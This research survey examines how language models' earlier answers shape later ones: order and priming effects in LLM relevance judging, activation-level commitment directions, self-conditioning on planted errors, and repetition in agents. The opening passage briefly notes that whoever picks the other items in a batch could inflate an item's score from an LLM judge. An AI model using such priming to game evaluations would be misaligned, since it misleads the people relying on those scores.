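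This is a push, like the one in Temkit's scores, and comparison with earlier items could explain both. It also gives someone who can choose the other items in a batch an obvious way to raise their own item's score. The group has since tried to reduce the effect by prompting models with personality profiles (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*).

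However, *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* starts from the idea that a model may judge a passage better when it can see others alongside it. The method grades the same passages several times, in batches with different orders and members, and combines the results. A passage that follows strong ones in one batch may follow weak ones in another, so some of the threshold priming should average out, which can't happen with a single batch in a fixed order.

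### When seeing earlier answers reduces a bias

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same question in 30 new sessions, and then 30 times in one conversation. When the question was to pick a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time in the new sessions. In the single conversation, where it could see its earlier answers, it gave each digit about 10% of the time.

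Their measure, the B-score of an answer $a$, is

$$B(a) = P_{\text{new sessions}}(a) - P_{\text{one conversation}}(a)$$

The B-score is the order effect with its sign reversed, averaged over the turns of the conversation. A positive B-score means the model gives an answer less often when it can see that it gave that answer before, which is a push away from the answer. The researchers shuffled the answer options at every turn, so a preference for a position in the list didn't cause the change.

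The experiment used 36 questions in four styles, and the size of the effect depended on the style. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the answer it favoured in new sessions.

| Kind of question | New sessions | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 77% | 29% |
| Opinion | 89% | 68% |
| Hard factual question | 68% | 39% |

Answers to easy factual questions hardly changed. GPT-4o also gave the same answer at every turn on some opinion questions, which Vo and colleagues take as a sign of a real preference.

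The push away from earlier answers is simplest to explain for the random questions. Thirty 7s in a row would be a poor answer to thirty requests for a random digit, and the model can detect the repetition only if its earlier answers are in its context. People also avoid long streaks when they invent coin flips. The push is therefore compatible with sensible use of the history, which shows which answers the series still lacks.

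Vo and colleagues compare the change in answers to hard questions to reflection. Another explanation is that a user who repeats a question seems dissatisfied with the answer, so the model gives a different one. In either case, a change is some evidence that the original answer was wrong, because wrong answers tended to change more than right ones. Adding the B-score to other rules for accepting or rejecting an answer made those decisions 9.3 percentage points more accurate on the researchers' own questions, with cut-offs chosen to maximise accuracy.

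The digits are evenly spread only over the whole conversation. The first answer has no earlier ones to influence it, so a user who asks for only one random digit will still usually get a 7.

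## One earlier answer, traced inside the model

Unlike Temkit's experiment, Armstrong's keeps the earlier question the same and changes only its answer. Anyone can download the weights of all 22 models, so Armstrong could also follow the effect of that answer through the layers of the network. The models have 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen are *instruction-tuned*, meaning their developers trained them further to answer users in a chat. The other three are *base models*, which have only learned to predict text.

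### Two conversations that differ in one token

The questions are about 120 things: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups, such as lawyers. Each category has six yes-or-no questions. For chess, the questions are whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, and dangerous. Any of the six can come first and any of the other five second, which makes 30 ordered pairs for each thing and 3,600 in total.

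Each conversation begins with a system prompt, an instruction that developers put before the first message. Here it describes the model as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The system prompt is followed by the first question, an answer that Armstrong wrote for the model ("Yes" in one version and "No" in the other), and the second question.

Armstrong measures the second answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The *coupling* of a pair is the difference between the two versions:

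$$\text{coupling} = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{first answer yes})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{first answer yes})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{first answer no})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{first answer no})}$$

A coupling is positive (a pull) if a second yes is more likely after a first yes than after a first no, and negative (a push) if it is less likely.

A coupling of 1 multiplies the odds of yes by about 2.72. How much this changes the probability depends on where the probability starts.

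| Chance of yes after a first "no" | Chance of yes after a first "yes", if the coupling is 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 73% |
| 95% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 99.96% |

The logarithmic scale is a natural choice if the first answer works as evidence, because under Bayes' rule a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever their starting value. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats the examples in a prompt as evidence of this kind, except that each example adds a little less than the one before.

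An effect can look large in log-odds but change almost no answers, because in about two thirds of the test pairs, the instruction-tuned models already gave their answer to the second question at least 99% probability when it was asked alone. This saturation also spoiled most of Kang's comparisons. In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer moved the probability of a yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, the average was 71 points and every pair showed a pull.

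### The commitment direction

At each layer of the network, the model holds a long list of numbers for every token. This list is the token's *state*, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. Armstrong used these states to find what a first answer leaves behind:

1. Run the conversation as far as the first answer, with "Yes" as the answer, and record the state of that token.
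2. Do the same with "No".
3. Subtract the second state from the first. The result is the question's *commitment direction* at that layer.
4. Repeat this for another question, and compare the two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The conversation stops at the first answer, so the direction for "Is chess a sport?" can't contain anything about the question that will follow. Even so, the cosine between two questions' directions predicted their coupling. Armstrong picked the layer using half of the things and tested the prediction on the other half. The rank correlation between cosine and coupling was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model, and tended to be higher in larger models. (It would be 1 if both measures put the pairs in the same order.)

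Similar wording explains only part of this correlation. It was still between 0.27 and 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for how similar the questions' text and the model's states before the answer were. In ten of twelve untrained networks with the same architecture, its absolute value was below 0.13.

The test pairs were about new activities or foods but used the same 24 questions. A model that connects "honest" with "trustworthy" for lawyers probably does so for bankers too, so the 1,800 test pairs per model amount to far fewer independent tests. The prediction was also weaker where it would be most useful, when the first answer had a real chance of changing the second. The correlation averaged 0.53 when the model's confidence in its second answer was below 90%, compared with 0.75 when it was at least 99%. The cosine is the same whichever question comes first, so it can't explain why a pair's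 coupling might change when the order is reversed.

### Taking the direction out

A correlation doesn't show that the direction causes the coupling, so Armstrong removed it. The commitment directions of different questions have a large part in common, and averaging them gives one shared direction, $g$. At every token, across a band of layers, Armstrong changed the state $h$ to

$$h - (h \cdot g - m)\,g$$

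Here $h \cdot g$ is the state's component along the shared direction, and $m$ is the average of that component in ordinary text. The edit sets the component to $m$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

Removing the shared direction left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, whatever the model's confidence in its second answer. Removing a random direction from the same layers left 75% to 106%. This is much stronger evidence that the shared direction mediates the effect than the correlation is.

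The edit has to cover many layers and tokens because the information spreads. In the Qwen models, it stays at the answer token for roughly the first 35% to 65% of the layers, and then attention heads copy it to the tokens of the second question. Editing only the answer token, at one layer, left 16% to 88% of the coupling because later tokens already held some of the information. In the base models and the three smallest instruction-tuned ones, ten attention heads carried all of the coupling. In the models with 70 billion parameters or more, the ten most important heads carried only 28% to 40%, so switching off a few heads would not remove the coupling.

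The edit did much more damage in some cases than in others. Armstrong measured the damage partly by *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. Most of the damage came from editing the first token of the input, where many models concentrate their attention regardless of the text. Leaving that token unedited greatly reduced the damage.

| Instruction-tuned model | Rise in perplexity, every token edited | Rise in perplexity, first token left alone | Answers to single questions that stayed the same, first token left alone |
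|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,440% | 10% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 0.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 0.2% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 1.3% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 0.3% | 91% |
| The other 14 | 0–8% | 0–1% | 78–99% |

The most worrying results are in the last column, which covers questions with no history. These have no earlier answer to remove, so a perfect edit would leave the model's answers unchanged. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, the edit flipped more than a third of them. The shared direction evidently carries some of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, as well as the trace of its last answer. Losing that tendency may explain part of the lost coupling in those two models.

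Armstrong advises against using the edit in practice without first testing it on the intended task. The tests did not include tasks that depend on consistency between turns, where removing the coupling could do harm.

### Pull before instruction tuning, often push after it

In the three base models, a yes usually made the next yes more likely, and between 63% and 93% of each model's pairs showed this pull. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, most pairs showed a push instead. The majority was narrow in seven of those 15, where 41% to 48% of pairs showed a pull. In the other eight, 36% or fewer did.

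Armstrong also tested how the shared direction affects the answer to each second question, by taking the conversation with "No" as the first answer and adding a fixed step toward "Yes" to that token's state. If momentum were the only effect, the step would always make a second "Yes" more likely. The table compares the three base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Pairs that showed a pull | Questions on which the step toward yes made a second yes less likely |
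|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release | 12% | 96% |

Some pushes are sensible, since a person who has just called a tomato a fruit should be less willing to call it a vegetable. But the meaning of the questions can't explain the whole pattern, because the base and instruction-tuned models got the same questions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 also showed a push in 88% of the pairs, and it seems unlikely that so many pairs contain questions that count against each other.

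The best evidence against an explanation based on meaning comes from the same model. Armstrong repeated the experiment with the same questions, inserted answers and weights, but changed the system prompt to call the model a helpful assistant instead of an adult taking a survey. The share of pairs that showed a pull rose from 12% to 81%, and the ten attention heads that had mattered most under the survey prompt now worked against the coupling.

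This reversal was unusually large. In five other models, the same change of prompt moved the share by −3 to +17 points. However, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is also the only model in Kang's study of survey pairs, so the order effects it measured may depend heavily on how the prompt described the model's role.

Armstrong doesn't explain why the survey prompt has this effect. One possibility is that people's survey answers vary, so a model imitating a respondent avoids giving the same answer again, much as GPT-4o avoided repeating its random digits. Testing this would need more than two prompts.

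An earlier answer leaves a trace that looks much the same from one question to the next. Whether the trace makes the model more or less likely to repeat that answer depends on the second question, the model's training and the prompt. Simple momentum therefore doesn't explain how most of these models behave. Anyone who wants to predict which way a model's answers will move has to measure it with the prompt they plan to use.

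#### Repeated words and repeated questions

A second experiment found a similar change with training. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, had 15 models sort words into "living" and "nonliving". Each word came up four times, with 1 to 15 other words in between, and the model could see its earlier answers. By the fourth time, all seven base models gave the right answer a much higher probability than at first. Most of the eight instruction-tuned models improved less, and the improvement usually shrank as the gap grew. Two of them, versions of Mistral and Qwen2.5-14B, did worse on the repeated word than the first time.

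Ren and Wang then switched off the ten attention heads whose attention to the earlier word best predicted the improvement. In the base version of Llama 3, this cut the gain in log-odds from 6.89 to 2.62, while switching off ten random heads cut it only to 6.12. In the instruction-tuned version, the gain fell only from 2.05 to 1.97. Ren and Wang suggest that later training may teach models to avoid repetition, though they can't say which stage does so. Forty people who did a version of the same task got faster with repetition and never showed the reversal.

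When a user asks a model the same question again, the model's earlier answer can still strongly influence its next one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked for a final answer, often with advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when they had replaced it with "xx".

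In another test, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even and wrote the wrong number into its earlier reply. The model abandoned that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not blindly copying its earlier replies. This result agrees with the calculation for runs of identical answers, since the question was easy.

### Whose answer, and what kind of yes?

Armstrong calls the effect "self-commitment", but the models didn't generate their first answers, which were inserted. If a model gives one answer to a question 99% of the time, it would give the other inserted answer at most 1% of the time. Much of the coupling therefore comes from comparing an ordinary reply with a very odd one, such as a denial that chess is a game.

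Instruction-tuned models respond differently to text they didn't write. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B replies that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. It predicted the next token more confidently when processing its own replies than when processing the others'. The base version showed no such difference. The effect grew with model size and was practically absent in models of about 2 billion parameters. Inserted answers may therefore be a better substitute for a model's own answers in Armstrong's smallest models than in the largest.

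It is also unclear whether the earlier answer has to be the model's own to have this effect. The experiment did not test the same "Yes" from the user or a third person. *Who Flips?* (2026) varied the source in a different setting, by giving seven models an argument against their answer. The models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when the prompt attributed the argument to their own earlier output than when it named no source. So whose answer it is seems to matter somewhat, but a "Yes" from someone else might have much of the same effect.

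The yes-or-no format causes another ambiguity. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a single "yes" combines a verdict, a word and a position in the list of options. Armstrong averaged over both orders of the options to control for position, and tried "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No" with six models. But "Yes" and "True" both express agreement, so this doesn't separate the verdict from the act of agreeing. Asking whether most lawyers are *dishonest* would separate them, because "No" would then express the same opinion as "Yes" does when the question is whether they are honest. If the opinion in the first answer is what matters, that "No" should affect the answer about trustworthiness the same way that "Yes" does.

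Both questions in a pair are also about the same thing, so the experiment doesn't show how an answer about chess affects the answer to a later question about tomatoes. The egg quiz and the runs of identical answers depend on carry-over between unrelated questions, and the shared direction might not be involved in that.

### The "geometric trap"

*Old Habits Die Hard* has a different geometric account, and in its conversations the models wrote their own answers. It follows three kinds of behaviour from turn to turn: giving a wrong factual answer, refusing a request, and sycophancy. For each behaviour, its measure of persistence is

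$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{present last turn}) + P(\text{absent} \mid \text{absent last turn})$$

If the last turn makes no difference, the sum is 1. For example, a model that refuses 70% of requests regardless of history scores 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Across three open models and six sets of questions, the sum averaged 1.31. Refusals persisted most, at nearly 1.6, and wrong factual answers least, at about 1.1.

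The geometric part compares the model's average state when the behaviour is present with its average state when it is absent. The angle between the two was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals but only 6 to 14 degrees for wrong answers. Behaviours with larger angles persisted more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The paper concludes that a large angle traps the model in whichever state it is in.

Much of the persistence can be explained more simply by the order of the questions. The conversations grouped similar questions together, so a harmful request usually followed another harmful request, and a model with no memory would have refused both. When the researchers shuffled the topics, the average score fell to 1.06 although the angles hardly changed, so a wide angle is not enough to trap a model.

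One check comes closer to isolating the effect of the history. It compared the same questions after different previous turns in Llama 3.1 8B, using only questions that had produced both outcomes. The scores average about 1.10, which suggests a real effect, but a much weaker one than one would infer from 1.31.

Armstrong's account has better causal support, because removing the direction removed most of the effect. *Old Habits Die Hard* reports only a correlation between angle and persistence. The two results can both be true, since a model could tend to keep refusing once it has refused and still be less likely to say yes after saying yes.

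*Old Habits Die Hard* also includes two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Armstrong's method can't be used on them because outsiders can't access their internal states. Their scores for wrong answers and sycophancy ranged from 0.99 to 1.40, roughly similar to those of the open models. The topics were not shuffled for that comparison, so similar neighbouring questions could account for much of the effect there too.

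## Models that repeat their own mistakes and actions

Armstrong planted one answer and measured its effect on the next. A model working through a long task accumulates hundreds of its own replies, some of them wrong. If wrong replies make further mistakes more likely, the model will do worse as the task goes on, even if the steps get no harder.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total.

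| Turn | Word | Its number | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 |

Models made almost no mistakes on the separate parts of this task, looking up numbers and adding two numbers, even in long conversations. They made more mistakes when they had to do both and carry a total forward.

### What constant accuracy would predict

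Suppose a model gets each turn right with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The chance that it makes no mistake in $H$ turns is $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and solving for $H$ gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When $s$ is one half, $H$ is the number of turns after which the model has a 50% chance of having made at least one mistake.

| Accuracy per turn | Turns until the chance of a flawless record falls to a half |
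|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

When accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish. Sinha and colleagues argue from this that small gains on short tests can make a large difference on long tasks.

The models did much worse than their first turns suggested. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on turn 1, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so the formula's assumption of constant accuracy was wrong.

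### Rewriting the history

The decline could come from the growing length of the input or from the mistakes in it. In an ordinary conversation the two increase together. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, in the same format, and chose what share would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Earlier mistakes can't explain a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 if the history contains none. If accuracy at turn 100 then falls further as the share of planted errors rises, the further drop must come from something other than length, because the number of turns is the same.

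They found both declines and call the one caused by errors *self-conditioning*. Their baseline is the flawless history instead of the isolated condition.

A reply counts as correct if it equals the previous total in the history plus the new number, even when the previous total is wrong. For example, if the researchers had changed the −7 at turn 3 to −9, the correct reply at turn 4 would be −41. Self-conditioning therefore means making new mistakes as well as carrying old ones forward.

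A model that corrected a wrong total by going back to an earlier total would lose a mark for it, but this probably explains little of the decline. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn, so they could rarely have recalculated a total when errors were frequent.

The planted errors don't share an answer, so the model can't be making new mistakes just by copying a number. But replies earlier in the conversation are often wrong, and a model trained to predict text might well continue that pattern. Sinha and colleagues suggest much the same, and compare the effect to a drift toward a "personality that makes errors". Their experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

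### Larger models, reasoning and self-checking

Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length. After a flawless history, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, all with reasoning off, were nearly perfect at turn 100. They still got worse as the researchers added errors to the history. This is what we would expect if self-conditioning is a by-product of picking up patterns, since larger models are better at that.

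Reasoning models did not show the effect. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue the text. They add that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help the model start each turn afresh.

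They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier totals. This may matter because all the words are still in the conversation, so a reasoning model can add up the numbers again from the start and ignore its old replies. It might be less protected from its own mistakes in a task where it has to build on earlier work.

Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when the researchers told them to think step by step and gave them histories with written-out reasoning, some of it wrong. When the researchers left the reasoning out of the history, the models copied the format of the bare answers and stopped reasoning after a few turns, despite the instruction.

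Self-checking had mixed results. At each turn, the researchers told the model to verify its last total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma 3 did better at first, but the checks used up its context window (the amount of text a model can read at once), and its accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without them. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

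Hiding most of the history worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its context included fewer of its recent turns. The running sum is ideal for this, because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

### Wrong attempts at the same problem

Reasoning protects models much less when the history contains a wrong attempt at the problem they have to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to verify each one, and asked for a new solution. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, and took the wrong solutions from those models' attempts.

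| Accuracy on hard science questions | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 36% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58% | 34% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 17% | 13% |

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only on competition mathematics, where they usually lost no more than a few points. Telling the open models in the prompt that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. When the models had themselves correctly rejected the draft, Nemotron models did about as well as they did without a draft, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse.

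In a puzzle called the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, so the structure of one solution can be compared with another. After the models were asked to check a wrong draft, their new solutions resembled it more than the solutions they wrote without a draft did, because they were reusing parts of its approach.

This is a problem for systems that ask a model to revise its own work repeatedly. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round of revision. Taking a vote among independent attempts made it more accurate.

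Models perform worse when wrong answers are repeated in the conversation. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers to a question into the model's earlier turns and then asked the question again, without any correction from the user. In small open models, performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated wrong answers rose from one to five.

Nam and colleagues reduced the problem with reinforcement learning. They planted mistakes in the history and rewarded the model for reaching the right answer anyway. When the history was misleading, these models did 43% to 60% better than models given the same kind of training without planted mistakes.

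Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, had less success with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate written corrections of planted errors. Their models often flagged an error and then repeated it. Wu and colleagues found that a large part of the problem was that the planted errors differed from the models' own.

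### Counting correctly until something interferes

Keeping a running total takes several skills, so a wrong total doesn't show which skill failed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored these skills separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, kept a ledger for 400 steps. Each message contained a short code and two numbers. The model had to write how many records it had processed so far, repeat the code in capitals and add the two numbers, or flag the record as a duplicate if the code had come up before. Its own replies stayed in the conversation history.

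In 20 trials, or 8,000 steps, the model never miscounted. The count goes up by one each time, so continuing the pattern gives the right answer. The rate of mistakes in the code or the sum stayed below half a percent per step, with no clear rise.

The model got worse at spotting duplicates, with its error rate rising from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of this increase was inevitable, because long gaps between repeats, such as 300 steps, can only occur late in the task. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, the model missed duplicates no more often late in the task than early on. But it also wrongly flagged new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 cases before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 cases after it.

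Self-conditioning doesn't seem to be the whole reason. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, duplicate errors still became more frequent in the second half. This evidence is weak because there were only five such late errors on each of the two machines used, but the check is useful and most studies of long tasks leave it out.

The model had counted perfectly, but when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, it lost count in all 20 trials. Its errors on the codes and sums hardly changed. In another test, Serval let the model count to about 100 and then added 10 to one of its replies. In all 20 trials, the model went on counting from the wrong number.

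That last result is an inherited mistake, not self-conditioning. Each new count was still one more than the previous one, as the task required, and would have been correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring.

An exact reminder of the right count before every message fixed the problem, usually at the next step. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the model lost count in 15 of 20 trials without the reminder, in none with it, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced it. A single reminder after the first miscount was much less reliable, and in 5 of those 15 trials the model never got back to the right number. The reminders came from an experimenter who knew the count, so a real system would need another reliable record, such as a counter in ordinary software.

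### Agents that repeat their actions

An *agent* is a model that acts in a series of steps. At each step, the model writes an action, and a program carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next action. Its history therefore fills up with its own actions and their results.

Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of agents that had failed at realistic tasks and estimated how many had repeated earlier mistakes until they got stuck. The share was about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for AI assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores). These figures are judgments and cover only failed attempts. An agent may also repeat itself because it can't find a better action.

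Wang, An and colleagues (2026) show in *The Cost of Failure* that such records can greatly overstate the effect of past failures. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of ALFWorld games in which no action had failed, and in 6.7% of those in which failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history. The gap arises partly because hard games produce more failures and each failure uses up one of the agent's limited moves. When the researchers inserted failures into the history while keeping the state of the game and the number of remaining moves the same, success fell by only 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than it did with neutral text of the same length.

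So failures in the history do some harm themselves, at least in this game, but that harm accounts for a small part of the raw difference.

#### Clearing the history

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, report larger gains from removing history altogether. They call an agent's tendency to imitate its own previous replies *conversational inertia*. Qwen3-8B repeated its last action 22% of the time in a maze and 28% in a crafting game.

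They tested agents in eight environments, including the maze, ALFWorld, WebShop, Hangman and the number puzzle 2048, and compared four ways of handling the history:

- keep all of it, or as much as a set limit for the environment allowed
- keep only the last six turns
- let it grow to 12 turns, then cut it back to the latest one and start again
- do the same, but add a summary of what was cut

| Average score in eight environments | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
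|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| Last six turns | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Periodic clearing | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| Periodic clearing with summaries | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |

Periodically clearing the history worked best in all three models, although it barely beat a six-turn history in Llama. Much of Qwen3-8B's gain over the full history came from the maze task, where its score rose from 39 to 83.

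Clearing the history worked better than keeping six turns, and input length can't explain the difference because the average was about the same for both. Wan and colleagues explain that a six-turn history always contains six recent actions to imitate, whereas clearing leaves the agent with just one at regular intervals. The summaries added no benefit on average, which suggests that the improvement came from deleting the old turns.

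Another maze test resembles the running-sum test with rewritten histories. The agent always started from the same position, but the researchers planted four earlier moves in its history, either an efficient path (left, left, up, up) or a pointless loop (right, left, right, left). After the loop, agents with a six-turn history scored 3.1, and agents whose history was periodically cleared scored 32.8.

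The agent could see only the last six turns, so the planted moves were out of view for most of the 60-move game. Their effect lasted anyway, presumably because the agent had copied them and then copied its copies. The loop also shows less of the maze than the efficient path does, so missing information may cause some of the harm, but it would not explain why deleting more of the history at once helped.

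#### Training an agent to rely less on its past

Wan and colleagues also trained the models to resist inertia. At a given point in a game, they had the model choose an action twice, once with a long history in view and once with only the last six turns. If the two actions differed, they used direct preference optimisation to make the model more likely to choose the short-history action and less likely to choose the other.

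The method takes little effort because no one has to judge which action was better. It assumes that the action chosen with a short history is usually better, and the scores in the table support that on average. The training changed 0.4% of Qwen3-8B's parameters and raised its score with periodic clearing from 68.9 to 72.5. Llama gained only 0.6 points. The training examples came from the same eight environments as the test, but a smaller Qwen model also improved a little when trained on them.

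### Does the attention pattern cause the repetition?

The name "inertia" partly reflects a pattern Wan and colleagues found in the models' attention. When a model was writing the tenth token of a reply, for example, it attended unusually strongly to tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies. These matches form diagonal lines on a chart of attention. As the history grew, attention to the model's earlier replies increased, while attention to messages from the environment stayed about the same.

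An induction head that copied earlier replies could produce such diagonals. The training result gives some support to this explanation, because training reduced attention to matching positions by about 10% more than it reduced attention to earlier replies in general, even though nothing in the training examples singled out those positions.

Still, the diagonals could accompany the repetition without causing it. Agents usually write their replies in a fixed format, a thought followed by an action, so the same position tends to hold the same kind of content. A model that looked up its last action to avoid repeating it would also produce a diagonal. Clearing and training also change much more than this attention. Wan and colleagues say they do not claim to have identified the cause.

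A better test would be to leave the history in place, block only the attention to matching positions, and check whether the agent repeats itself less. That would be closer to what Armstrong did by removing the shared direction. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that switching off induction heads makes models worse at questions that follow a pattern, but its experiments used short prompts and no agents. In *The Cost of Conversation*, removing a model's earlier replies still helped when the rest of the text kept its positions, but this doesn't show how the replies had done harm.

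### What an agent loses with its history

Old turns can also hurt an agent's performance because they are out of date. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) found that an agent filling in expense forms in business software did better with only its last five tool calls (its requests to the software) than with the full history. The paper's explanation is that early responses describe a form that has since changed, so the agent may act on old values. Clearing old turns removes both outdated facts and past actions the agent might imitate, so a higher score afterward does not show which was the problem.

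On some tasks, clearing the history removes information the agent needs. GPT-4o-mini did best on ALFWorld and WebShop with its full history, scoring 62.0 and 45.5. With periodic clearing, it scored 54.5 and 39.8. An agent searching a house for an object, for example, should remember which cupboards it has opened.

The agent also needs some indication of what has failed. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), an agent built on a small model solved 42% of its tasks, and 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of actions that had already failed. Deleting each failure from the history made the repetition worse, because the agent then faces the same text as before and is likely to make the same choice. The paper concludes that the text has to change after a failure, but that the change should not be the addition of the failed action itself.

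Short records of past attempts may achieve this. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly revise a program to improve its results. One version kept about six recent attempts in full. Another reduced each attempt to a brief note on its strategy and outcome, which fit about 42 attempts into a third less text. After the early stages, 12.0% of the second version's attempts set a new best result, compared with 10.2% for the first. Merging all the older attempts into a single summary did worse than either, at 9.7%.

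For very long tasks, some developers restart the session and have the agent carry over notes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even though its software summarised the conversation whenever it grew too long. Restarting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each restart, the agent received an automatic message to update its notes, which it could read in the next session.

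*DeLoop* (2026) found that agents kept repeating tool calls that returned the same result, even when they had summaries designed to preserve their past actions. To address this, it trains the agent on its own recoveries. When an agent eventually breaks out of a loop, the training teaches it to take the action that broke the loop in place of the repeated one.

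## Long conversations: how much of the decline comes from earlier answers

Many users say that a chat model's answers get worse as a conversation goes on. Huang and colleagues found a complaint on Reddit that top-quality answers last for only three to five responses. The model's earlier answers are an obvious possible cause, but a long conversation also contains more text, puts the instructions further from the question, and may spread one request over several messages. Any of these could lower accuracy even if the earlier answers had no influence.

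### A science question after a long quiz

The simplest test puts unrelated material before a self-contained question. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) did this with six models and 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options. In the harshest version, the history was a long quiz on subjects such as law, history and marketing, with the answers filled in. The instructions, including the answer format, appeared only once, at the top. Another version repeated them just before the target question.

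| Accuracy on the science questions | No history | After 64,000 tokens of quiz | Same quiz, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.6% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% | 20.5% | 41.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.2% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.5% | 31.5% | 34.5% |

The abstract reports drops "as large as 73%", which is the relative fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This figure doesn't measure how much of its ability to answer science questions the model lost, because random guessing among four options gets 25% right, and three of the models did worse than that. A fixed preference for one letter can't explain those low scores, because the researchers shuffled the options.

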